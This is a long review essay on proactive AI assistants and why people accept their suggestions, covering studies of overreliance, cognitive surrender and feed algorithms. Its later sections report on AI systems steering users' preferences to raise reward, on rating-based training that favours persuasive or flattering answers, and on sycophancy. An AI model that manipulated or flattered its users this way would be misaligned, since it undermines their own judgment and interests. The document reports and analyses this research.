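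Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 clips of people's activity in coding, writing and daily life. More than half the offers made by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, were false alarms, compared with 23% of PRISM's. PRISM still caught 99% of the moments that called for help, as judged by a panel of three language models. On a sample of events, the panel agreed with human volunteers 89% of the time. The threshold formula explains only part of PRISM's performance. When the researchers tested thresholds in isolation, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than the one that varied with need (F1 of 81% against 70%). They attributed this to poor estimates of need.

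An always-present assistant can learn from what its user does on screen as well as from the suggestions the user accepts. Shao, Bian and colleagues built Coco, an assistant that continuously watches its user's screen (*Deep Personalization*, 2026). A model running on the user's own computer looks at screenshots, writes a short note about what the user is doing, adds it to a long-term memory, and decides whether to offer help. Coco treats the decision to speak as correct if the user engages with the offer and as a mistake if the user dismisses it.

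Learning from those two responses alone would gradually teach Coco to say nothing, since users can't dismiss a suggestion that never appears. To prevent this, Coco reviews the periods when it was silent and looks for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck, or asking an AI. It then writes corrected versions of its wrong decisions and uses them to retrain the model or revise the model's instructions.

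Coco counts a request for help as a missed opportunity, so it would record that it should have spoken sooner even if the user had worked on the problem for ten minutes and chosen a good moment to ask. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such signs point to possible needs but don't confirm what the user wanted.

Ten people used Coco for a week in their everyday computer work. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a miss. F1 calculated from these counts rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to Coco. The figures also leave out times when users wanted help but didn't ask for it.

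One of the researchers also used Coco for a week, and its instructions show what it learned. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help only when the user was filling in the item, not just scrolling past. Feedback from the 20 users in *ProAgent* (2025) also suggested that a relevant object or context isn't enough reason to offer help.

Coco adapted to some kinds of user much better than others. Shao and colleagues simulated four, including one who wanted as much automation as possible and one who wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck. With the model that did best overall, revising the instructions raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.52 for the automation enthusiast but left it at 0.39 for the learner. The other two models improved only slightly for the learner. Averaged over all four users, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%.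 One possible reason for the learner's results is that someone who rarely wants help provides few examples of when to give it. If real users follow this pattern, the people who most want to think for themselves will benefit least from an assistant that adapts to them.

A new assistant has no history with its user to learn from, and a few badly timed interruptions may make the user turn its suggestions off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore first trained an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, each of whom went through a week of daily activities and reacted to the assistant's interventions. The assistant learned how people typically express preferences about timing, priorities, tone, how much it may do without asking, and how it should adapt to different settings. Simple feedback from a real user then shifts the model's activations towards that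 user's preferences, without retraining the model.

In one study, 34 people more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and they reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the sessions went on. These results describe how people felt about the assistant, and someone who had got used to following it might give the same answers.

### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

Whether a user accepts a suggestion is the easiest signal to collect, but a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the assistant is doing well. Suppose Nora accepts 90 of her assistant's 100 suggestions. She may have considered each one and accepted only those that suited her, or the assistant may be much worse and she may have accepted nine in ten without reading them.

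| Nora's habit | Suggestions that suit her | Suitable ones she accepts | Unsuitable ones she accepts | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Considers each one | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Accepts nine in ten unread | 60 | 54 | 36 | 90% |

The assistant's log contains 90 acceptances and 10 dismissals in both cases. The cases differ in whether the 90 accepted suggestions suited her, which the log doesn't record, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

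The threshold also does little to hold the assistant back when a user habitually accepts what it sends. Suppose an assistant using PRISM's formula has learned that Nora accepts 90% of its messages. With the values used above, it should speak even when it estimates only a 5% chance that she needs help.

Ignored suggestions are hard to interpret too. Nora may have disagreed, been in a meeting, or never seen the notification. The assistant can learn a bit more from edits, since a person who rewrites half a draft has presumably read it.

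Whether programmers accept a Copilot suggestion depends a lot on what they are doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model given these labels predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for a model given only the logs. The researchers also tried using acceptance to choose which suggestions to show, but this could favour fragments over complete pieces of code, so a higher acceptance rate came with less useful help.

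Tang and colleagues warn that rewarding visible acceptance favours moments when accepting is easy. For Nora, these could easily be the gaps between meetings, when she has ten seconds to spare and a finished draft in front of her. They argue that designers should interpret acceptance rather than automatically maximise it. A separate problem is that an assistant that maximises acceptance may also change what its user wants.

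Acceptance still provides some information. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people general-knowledge questions while sensors tracked their skin conductance and mouse movements for signs of difficulty. The system offered explanations when a person seemed to be struggling in one block of questions, deliberately mistimed the offers in another, and timed them at random in a third.

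| Timing of offers | Offers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the person seemed to struggle | 68% | 62% |
| Deliberately mistimed | 39% | 51% |
| Random | 44% | 55% |

In this study, people accepted well-timed help more often and also benefited more from it. The researchers could measure the benefit because the questions had right answers. Dinner invitations don't, so an assistant that advises on them can tell only how often people accept its advice, not whether the advice helps them.

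### Proactive help compared with help on request

People may resist help they didn't ask for. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 people to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or a colleague, then tested AI help in a second experiment with 571 people. Unrequested help threatened people's sense of being competent and independent more than requested help did, which made them less willing to accept it. Whether the AI offered help or simply provided it made no significant difference.

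People reacted this way to imagined situations at work, where needing help can look like a failing. Few would feel that way about letting an assistant reorder their coffee, so such reactions may not prevent much overreliance in everyday life.

People who try proactive help often like it. In *Sensible Agent*, Du and Lee (2025) tested two assistants with 10 people who wore a headset in everyday situations such as reading a menu or shopping for groceries. One assistant waited for spoken requests. The other made suggestions unasked, and people could respond with a nod or a gesture. Mental demand averaged 21 out of 100 with the proactive assistant and 65 with the other. People also preferred the proactive one, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, even though each exchange took longer (28.5 seconds compared with 16.4). Du and Lee attribute the lower mental demand to people no longer having to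 form a question, though some of it may have come from not having to talk to a headset.

Writing studies test more directly whether people still feel in charge. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) had 11 engineers write short stories with two versions of an assistant. One responded only to typed requests. The other also prepared suggestions when the writer hadn't typed for 20 seconds and marked them with a small dot. The writers reported no significant drop in their sense that the text was theirs when using the proactive version, and one said, "It's me who accepts, chooses, and fixes the weird parts." They also rated that version higher for expressiveness.

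This result is evidence against the worry that an assistant takes the work away from the person by speaking first. Yoshida and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that a writer who has put effort into a request may feel bound to use the answer, while an unrequested suggestion is easy to throw away. Nora's notification would be harder to throw away, because saying no meant writing a new reply. Some writers did complain about bad timing and loss of control, and one said the thought process itself had value. With only 11 people, the study could also have missed a moderate drop in ownership.

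A larger study found that people can feel less ownership of a text even when they ask for every suggestion. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter for which they could request one AI sentence at a time, in an order that varied between participants. Ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale for the assisted texts, although the different kinds of writing may account for part of the gap. Together, the two studies suggest that AI help may weaken ownership whether the person or the assistant starts it, and they don't clearly show that the effect is worse when the assistant speaks first.

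However, people's sense of ownership can differ from how much of the text they actually wrote. When the AI's suggestions imitated the writer's own style, the sense of ownership recovered by 0.43 points, even though the share of suggested text in the final document rose by 5 percentage points.

All these comparisons were short, and proactive assistants were new to most people at the time. In the *ProAgent* study, 90% of participants had never used one. People's early resistance or delight may therefore not last.

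Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study began to expect help within about an hour of using the system. One said that she "kept waiting for it" in a block where it often failed to appear. Another felt relaxed because the AI would help anyway. The researchers took these comments as a sign that people may put off acting or judging for themselves in the hope of being helped. Of the 32 participants, 22 said they valued the system stepping in by itself, and 3 wanted more control.

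These interview comments come from a single session, so they can't show how common waiting is or whether it would last. But a person who has stopped working on a problem until the assistant speaks does want help when it arrives. Waiting would therefore raise the probability that help is wanted, and the threshold rule would then justify the assistant speaking more often.

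## Why people accept the assistant's advice

Nora may have sent the refusal her assistant wrote because she agreed with it, or because she was busy and trusted the assistant to be right. Psychologists had studied the second kind of acceptance for decades before chatbots existed, often in places like cockpits and control rooms.

### Omission, commission and complacency

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and named two opposite mistakes. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means relying on it too little, as when an operator ignores an alarm that is usually right.

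Misuse can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation didn't point it out. Nora makes this kind of error if her assistant fails to flag a letter from her landlord and she never answers it. Misuse can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person does what the automation recommends although other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Nora makes this kind if the assistant tells her she is free on Friday and she accepts an invitation despite the concert ticket on her fridge.

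An aid that is nearly always right can leave people worse off than no aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 students had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their flight instruments did better than those who also had the computer. This result depends on the instruments being good enough for the students to manage without the computer, and people often lack such a good alternative in everyday life.

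People tend to check an aid less as they come to trust it, which researchers call complacency. Some of this is sensible, because checking a good aid rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose an assistant makes 10 mistakes in 100 suggestions and its user checks half of the suggestions. About five mistakes get through. A better version makes only one mistake in 100, and the user notices the improvement and checks only one suggestion in 20. About one mistake now gets through, which leaves the user better off if the mistakes are similarly serious. But each mistake now has a 95% chance of getting through, up from 50%, so the user may be worse off if the remaining mistakes are the serious ones.

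According to a lecture published by NASA, the more automated a system is, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. Nora's assistant is highly automated, since it made most of the decisions about Sam's invitation itself.

Complacency also depends on what else a person is doing. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Nora was in that kind of situation when she read her notification between meetings.

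Even a person who pays attention can make an error of commission. She might check only part of the evidence, notice that it contradicts the aid but explain it away, or look straight at it without taking it in. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" hides such differences and leads organisations to prescribe training or new procedures that don't address every cause. Telling Nora to check her assistant's work would help if she had skipped the check, but probably not if she had looked at the concert ticket and failed to register the date.

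Making people feel responsible may help, though it isn't easy to do from outside. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots flying simulated flights that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If trained pilots misremember the evidence for their decisions, Nora's account of why she declined may not be reliable either.

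### Cognitive surrender

A cockpit aid mostly raises alarms and recommends actions, but a chatbot can also argue for its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool part of the work but keeps thinking, like someone who uses a calculator while filling in a tax return.

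In three experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Most participants could consult GPT-4o inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, always with a short, confident explanation.

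The first experiment was held in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. These figures include the almost half of questions on which people had the chatbot available but didn't open it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and otherwise rejected it but still got the question wrong.

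Using the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Some people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it comes from comparing people who were randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not.

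The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per question. Each person answered one question without AI, and the time limit cut accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people therefore had much to gain from correct advice but were unlikely to notice when it was wrong. Within this experiment, the time limit didn't reliably change how often people followed wrong advice, but in an analysis of all three experiments, it made them less likely to catch and correct the chatbot's mistakes.

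Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. So people can tell good answers from bad ones better than they usually do, but everyday decisions rarely come with rewards or immediate feedback. The group with rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and because everyone in it got both, it's unclear which one mattered.

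People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer.

### When following the AI pays

It is easy to read these results as showing that people are gullible. But they didn't know which answers were wrong, and following an AI that is right often enough can be a good bet. Let q be the probability that the AI is right. Using the rounded figures from the first experiment, access to it pays on average when

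25 × q > 15 × (1 − q),

which means that q must exceed 15/40, or 37.5%. (This has the same form as Horvitz's rule for when an assistant should speak.) The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it should have done better overall than people without it, and they did. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly, with break-even points calculated from the unrounded figures.

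| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | AI right half the time | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 51.3 | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 53% |

In the last row, people with rewards and feedback did so well by themselves that a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them. The better someone's own judgment is, the more accurate an assistant has to be to be worth following. The break-even points for the third experiment are less precise because its figures without AI come from a single question per person.

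The calculation assumes that a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, which may not hold outside the experiment. If a mistake caused by the AI does three times as much harm as an extra correct answer does good, the AI has to be right 64% of the time. The calculation also leaves out the time people save by not working out the answer themselves, which lowers the accuracy the AI needs, and what they would have learned by doing so, which raises it.

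People also need a rough idea of how accurate the AI is. Shaw and Nave didn't tell their participants its accuracy, but someone who had used chatbots could reasonably have expected one to solve short puzzles more than 37.5% of the time.

Finally, the calculation assumes that mistakes fall at random, as they did in the experiments. A real assistant's mistakes may cluster on the subjects its user knows best. Suppose Nora's assistant is right 90% of the time overall but only 30% of the time about how she feels. Always following it would benefit her overall, but she would do better to ignore it when it tells her that she is tired.

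Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not inherently irrational. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, says that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Nave's standard for a good system is stricter. It should help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong. Even participants given rewards and feedback did worse with a wrong chatbot, scoring 45.5%, than with no chatbot, when they scored 64.2%.

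The experiments don't show why people defer. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether the chatbot's human-like manner was a cause. They also used one type of puzzle and observed each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether people learn to spot bad answers with practice.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Overreliance on AI is hard to study because following AI is often sensible. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) therefore chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The table gives the share of questions they declined when no money was at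 stake.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request, pre-recorded | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to an always-present assistant, because those participants hadn't asked for advice. They abandoned the answer "I don't know" just as readily as participants who had asked.

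People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it. So some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for advice less often when they had the choice, and more of their answers were correct. But when the advice appeared automatically, they still declined only 7% of questions, while people without AI declined 39%.

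Under that payment rule, answering pays if you are more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74, so given what they believed, they were right to answer. But they were overconfident, since they got only 17% correct. Their confidence wasn't absurd, because when Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on some leading models, the models were often right on all but the hardest. Following the advice turned out badly in this experiment, but the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. It is also unknown whether people would give up saying "I don't know" as completely if the AI were usually right.

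"I don't know" is often a good answer in everyday life as well. Nora could have told Sam that she would let him know on Wednesday, once she had slept, but her assistant didn't draft that reply.

### Advice about health, careers and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that was much closer to the everyday use of a personal assistant than studies of puzzles and film trivia. The trial recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

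Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The high control figure makes the 75.6% less striking, because it suggests that people often report following whatever a chatbot proposes, perhaps because much of it is easy to do. The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have followed a friend's advice more or less often.

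Luettgau and colleagues varied three features of the chatbot's instructions. Only giving it the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers affected how often people followed its advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the chatbot knew far less than an assistant with access to months of messages and a calendar would. The researchers suggest that the effect could be larger in real use. That seems plausible, although an assistant with more information also has more chances to make a wrong inference that puts its user off.

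People may not be more careful about following advice when more is at stake. Luettgau and colleagues had language models rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised actions were, and found no clear relation between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. However, the researchers couldn't ethically assign people to high-stakes problems, so other differences between the conversations may hide some caution. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is evidence against the idea that they only accept advice to do what they already meant to do.

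Following the advice did little to improve people's well-being. People who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups were about the same. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. A broad measure of well-being could also miss a specific benefit, such as a stronger job application.

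These findings have limits. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because that seemed to be the expected answer. They had agreed to a single conversation, rather than receiving a stream of unrequested suggestions. The model was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, much older than those in current assistants. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages, though only 0.09% of messages needed replacing. Most people were therefore following reasonably safe advice, and their willingness to do so is weak evidence of how they would treat dangerous advice.

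### Advice that appeals to the user's values

Personal information may also affect which reasons an assistant gives. The same value can often support opposite decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone choosing between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. An adviser could appeal to friendship to recommend going, because turning up shows that you care, or to recommend staying home, because you can't keep a friendship going if you overextend yourself.

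Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers for each of eight dilemmas. One adviser matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision, and one only in its reasons. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the full match 31%, and the decision-only adviser 29%.

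Perhaps people wanted to hear a different view from someone who cared about the same things. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with advice that was classed as opposing their view. The preference also disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks, where they couldn't see what the adviser would say.

An assistant with a detailed user model can raise considerations that its user would take seriously, but it can also make almost any recommendation sound like the user's own thinking. Nora's assistant could have justified declining by saying that Sam deserves her company when she is rested. Nora would have found that harder to dismiss than a remark about her calendar, even though it was no better supported.

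People were less willing to let an adviser do things for them than to hear its opinion. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when choosing one to consult, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. People whose values clearly favoured one side were more likely to turn down consultation and drafting. All these tasks were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to refuse an imaginary draft than a finished one that arrives during a busy day.

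### Questions with no right answer

The break-even calculation doesn't work for the many personal questions that have no right answer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at how people ask, distinguishing questions that hand a judgment to the AI from questions that ask for help in making one. Nora might have asked either kind of question about Sam.

| Task | Handing over the judgment | Asking for help with it |
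| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding someone | Is Sam annoyed with me? | What are some ways to read Sam's message? |
| Judging | Is it rude to say no again? | How might different people see it? |
| Choosing | Should I go on Thursday? | What are my options for Thursday? |
| Writing | Tell Sam I can't come. | Make my reply to Sam warmer. |

In two public collections of chatbot conversations, users handed over the judgment in more than 90% of personal questions about understanding or judging, and in about 45% of those about choosing an action. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to chatbots between December 2022 and August 2026, and found that the share in which users handed over a judgment rose during that time. These 52 people regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold for everyone. People who ask for a verdict also may not accept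 it. Someone who asks "Should I go?" and is disappointed to be told no may realise that she wants to go.

People seem to treat an AI as more of an authority than they do a person. In one experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision with an AI or with someone they believed was another participant. They handed over a judgment in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed person. The supposed person was a language model playing a human, so its style of conversation may explain part of the difference.

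People may accept an assistant's advice partly because, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, those who find AI dependable on factual questions come to expect the same certainty on personal ones. They may also accept it more readily when the assistant seems human. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who described AI in warmer terms were more likely to ask it for a judgment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that human-like qualities make an AI appear to have the abilities a task requires, which can lead people to defer to it more than its demonstrated abilities justify.

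The chatbot's behaviour matters too. In a three-week study of 1,015 people, participants handed over judgments in 5.4% of their messages when the chatbot consistently agreed with them, 5.5% when it consistently challenged them, and 4.4% when it was balanced. People may learn to ask for verdicts from a chatbot that consistently takes a side, whether for or against them.

Of the 52 people who donated their messages, only 12 correctly named the role they most often gave the AI, and people tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they wanted to hand over fewer judgments. But when Cheng and colleagues showed pairs of responses to 200 other people, these participants preferred the responses that supplied a judgment, even though they thought the alternatives would better help them develop their own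 interpretation.

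## How repeated suggestions can change what people want

Each time Nora responds to a suggestion, her assistant updates its estimate of her tastes and uses it to choose the next suggestion. Recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, posts or products people see, have worked this way for years.

If tastes never changed, this loop would mostly be good, because the system's estimate of them would tend to improve with each round. But people's tastes depend partly on what they have done lately. Someone who watches cycling videos for a month may come to like cycling, and the system will then correctly record a taste that it helped to create.

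The loop can also go wrong when nobody's tastes change, because the system records responses only to its own suggestions. Suppose Nora accepts nine in ten dinner suggestions of any kind. If her assistant suggests takeaway eight times and cooking twice, its log will show about seven takeaways and two home-cooked meals. A system that compared acceptance rates would find no difference, but one that only counted meals would infer that Nora prefers takeaway.

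An assistant can have more influence in this loop than a recommender, because a recommender usually shows a list and lets the person pick, while an assistant often proposes a single option and can also carry it out.

### How a system can gain by changing its user

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a score, called a reward, that stands for what people want. They normally assume that these preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets a person's preferences depend on what the system does. The designer then has to decide which preferences to score the system by, such as those the person had before using it or those they have afterwards.

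In an invented example, Nora's assistant suggests what to have for dinner on ten evenings, and she follows each suggestion. At the start, she values an evening of home cooking at 6 and takeaway at 5. After three evenings of takeaway, she is used to it and values it at 8, while cooking is still worth 6 to her. The assistant can suggest takeaway every evening, which steers her tastes toward takeaway, or cooking every evening, which doesn't change them.

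| Tastes used for scoring | Takeaway every evening | Cooking every evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora's tastes on each evening | 3 × 5 + 7 × 8 = 71 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Nora's original tastes | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Nora's tastes on the last evening | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 6 = 60 |

Steering scores 11 points higher when each evening is judged by her tastes at the time, but 10 points lower when every evening is judged by the tastes she started with. This is a problem even if the assistant doesn't intend to manipulate her. If the training process rewards a high total of momentary satisfaction, it will favour whatever pattern of suggestions produces 71.

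How far ahead the system plans also matters. Steering loses 1 point on each of the first three evenings and gains 2 on each evening after that, so its total is higher from the fifth evening on. An assistant that planned only four evenings ahead would suggest cooking. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified world in which a person has two possible sets of tastes and can't go back after the change. If the new tastes give a higher average reward in the long run, a system scored on momentary tastes gains from changing the person, provided it plans far enough ahead.

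Developers can't prevent bad influence just by making systems short-sighted, because some of it brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will show it, while a system that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

They argue that common training methods already resemble the first or last row of the table. When a recommender learns from clicks over time, each click comes from the person as they are at that moment, which is the first row. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the last row, because the rater judges a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

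One fix is to score by the user's original tastes, which in Nora's case gives the answer she would have chosen at the start. But this also stops the system from following her when she has good reasons to change. If she takes up evening classes in March and no longer enjoys cooking after them, the assistant will keep pushing recipes. The models in Yang's experiment that resisted rehiring Alex had a similar fault. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that scores by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to dislike it.

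Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some lead to influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the system hardly acts. One cautious objective allows a course of action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system. If Nora would otherwise have cooked, takeaway every evening fails this test, because by her original tastes it scores 50 and cooking scores 60. A better recipe that she would value at 7 both before and after would pass. But when the versions of a person disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option that passes.

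That would rule out a lot of help that people want. If the table compared swimming with television instead of takeaway with cooking, the same numbers would describe a good coach. Nora would grumble through three sessions and then enjoy the next seven more than she ever enjoyed television. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about one of their own examples, where the same mathematics looks desirable with a different story attached. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. If so, designers have to decide which changes are acceptable, and they can't work that out from the scores.

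### What experiments on social media feeds found

The dinner example uses made-up numbers to show that a system can gain from changing its user. The best field evidence on how much real systems change people comes from social media feeds. A feed algorithm can affect what people see, how much they use the platform, and what they think, but it can change some of these without changing the others.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement with the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. So a feed can hold people's attention without changing their opinions,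 at least over one experiment.

Independent researchers got a different result on X in an experiment published in 2025. They used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. Moving these posts changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The experiment shows the effect that deliberately reranking such posts can have, but it did not measure the effect of X's own algorithm.

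In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Some had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

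| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since about 3,800 participants started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

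Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share of conservative posts rose only slightly, from 15% to 17%. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how polarised they felt. The algorithm seems to have shifted opinions on current issues, which may be easier to change than party loyalty.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts they keep seeing after it is switched off. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people whose algorithm had been switched on than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This could also explain why the Meta study found no effect, since it only switched algorithms off.

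The asymmetry may also arise because people who choose the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. The algorithmic feed is the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out a difference in personality.

The finding about followed accounts is the most useful one for understanding assistants. Nora's assistant might suggest takeaway for three weeks, save two restaurants and set up a standing order for Fridays. If she then turned off its suggestions, the standing order would remain, and perhaps so would her taste for takeaway. Comparing her dinners before and after she turned them off would therefore show little change, making the assistant look harmless.

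### Flattering advice

An assistant can affect a person's judgment through what it says as well as what it selects. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI excessively agrees with its user or flatters them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is and how it affects people who ask for advice.

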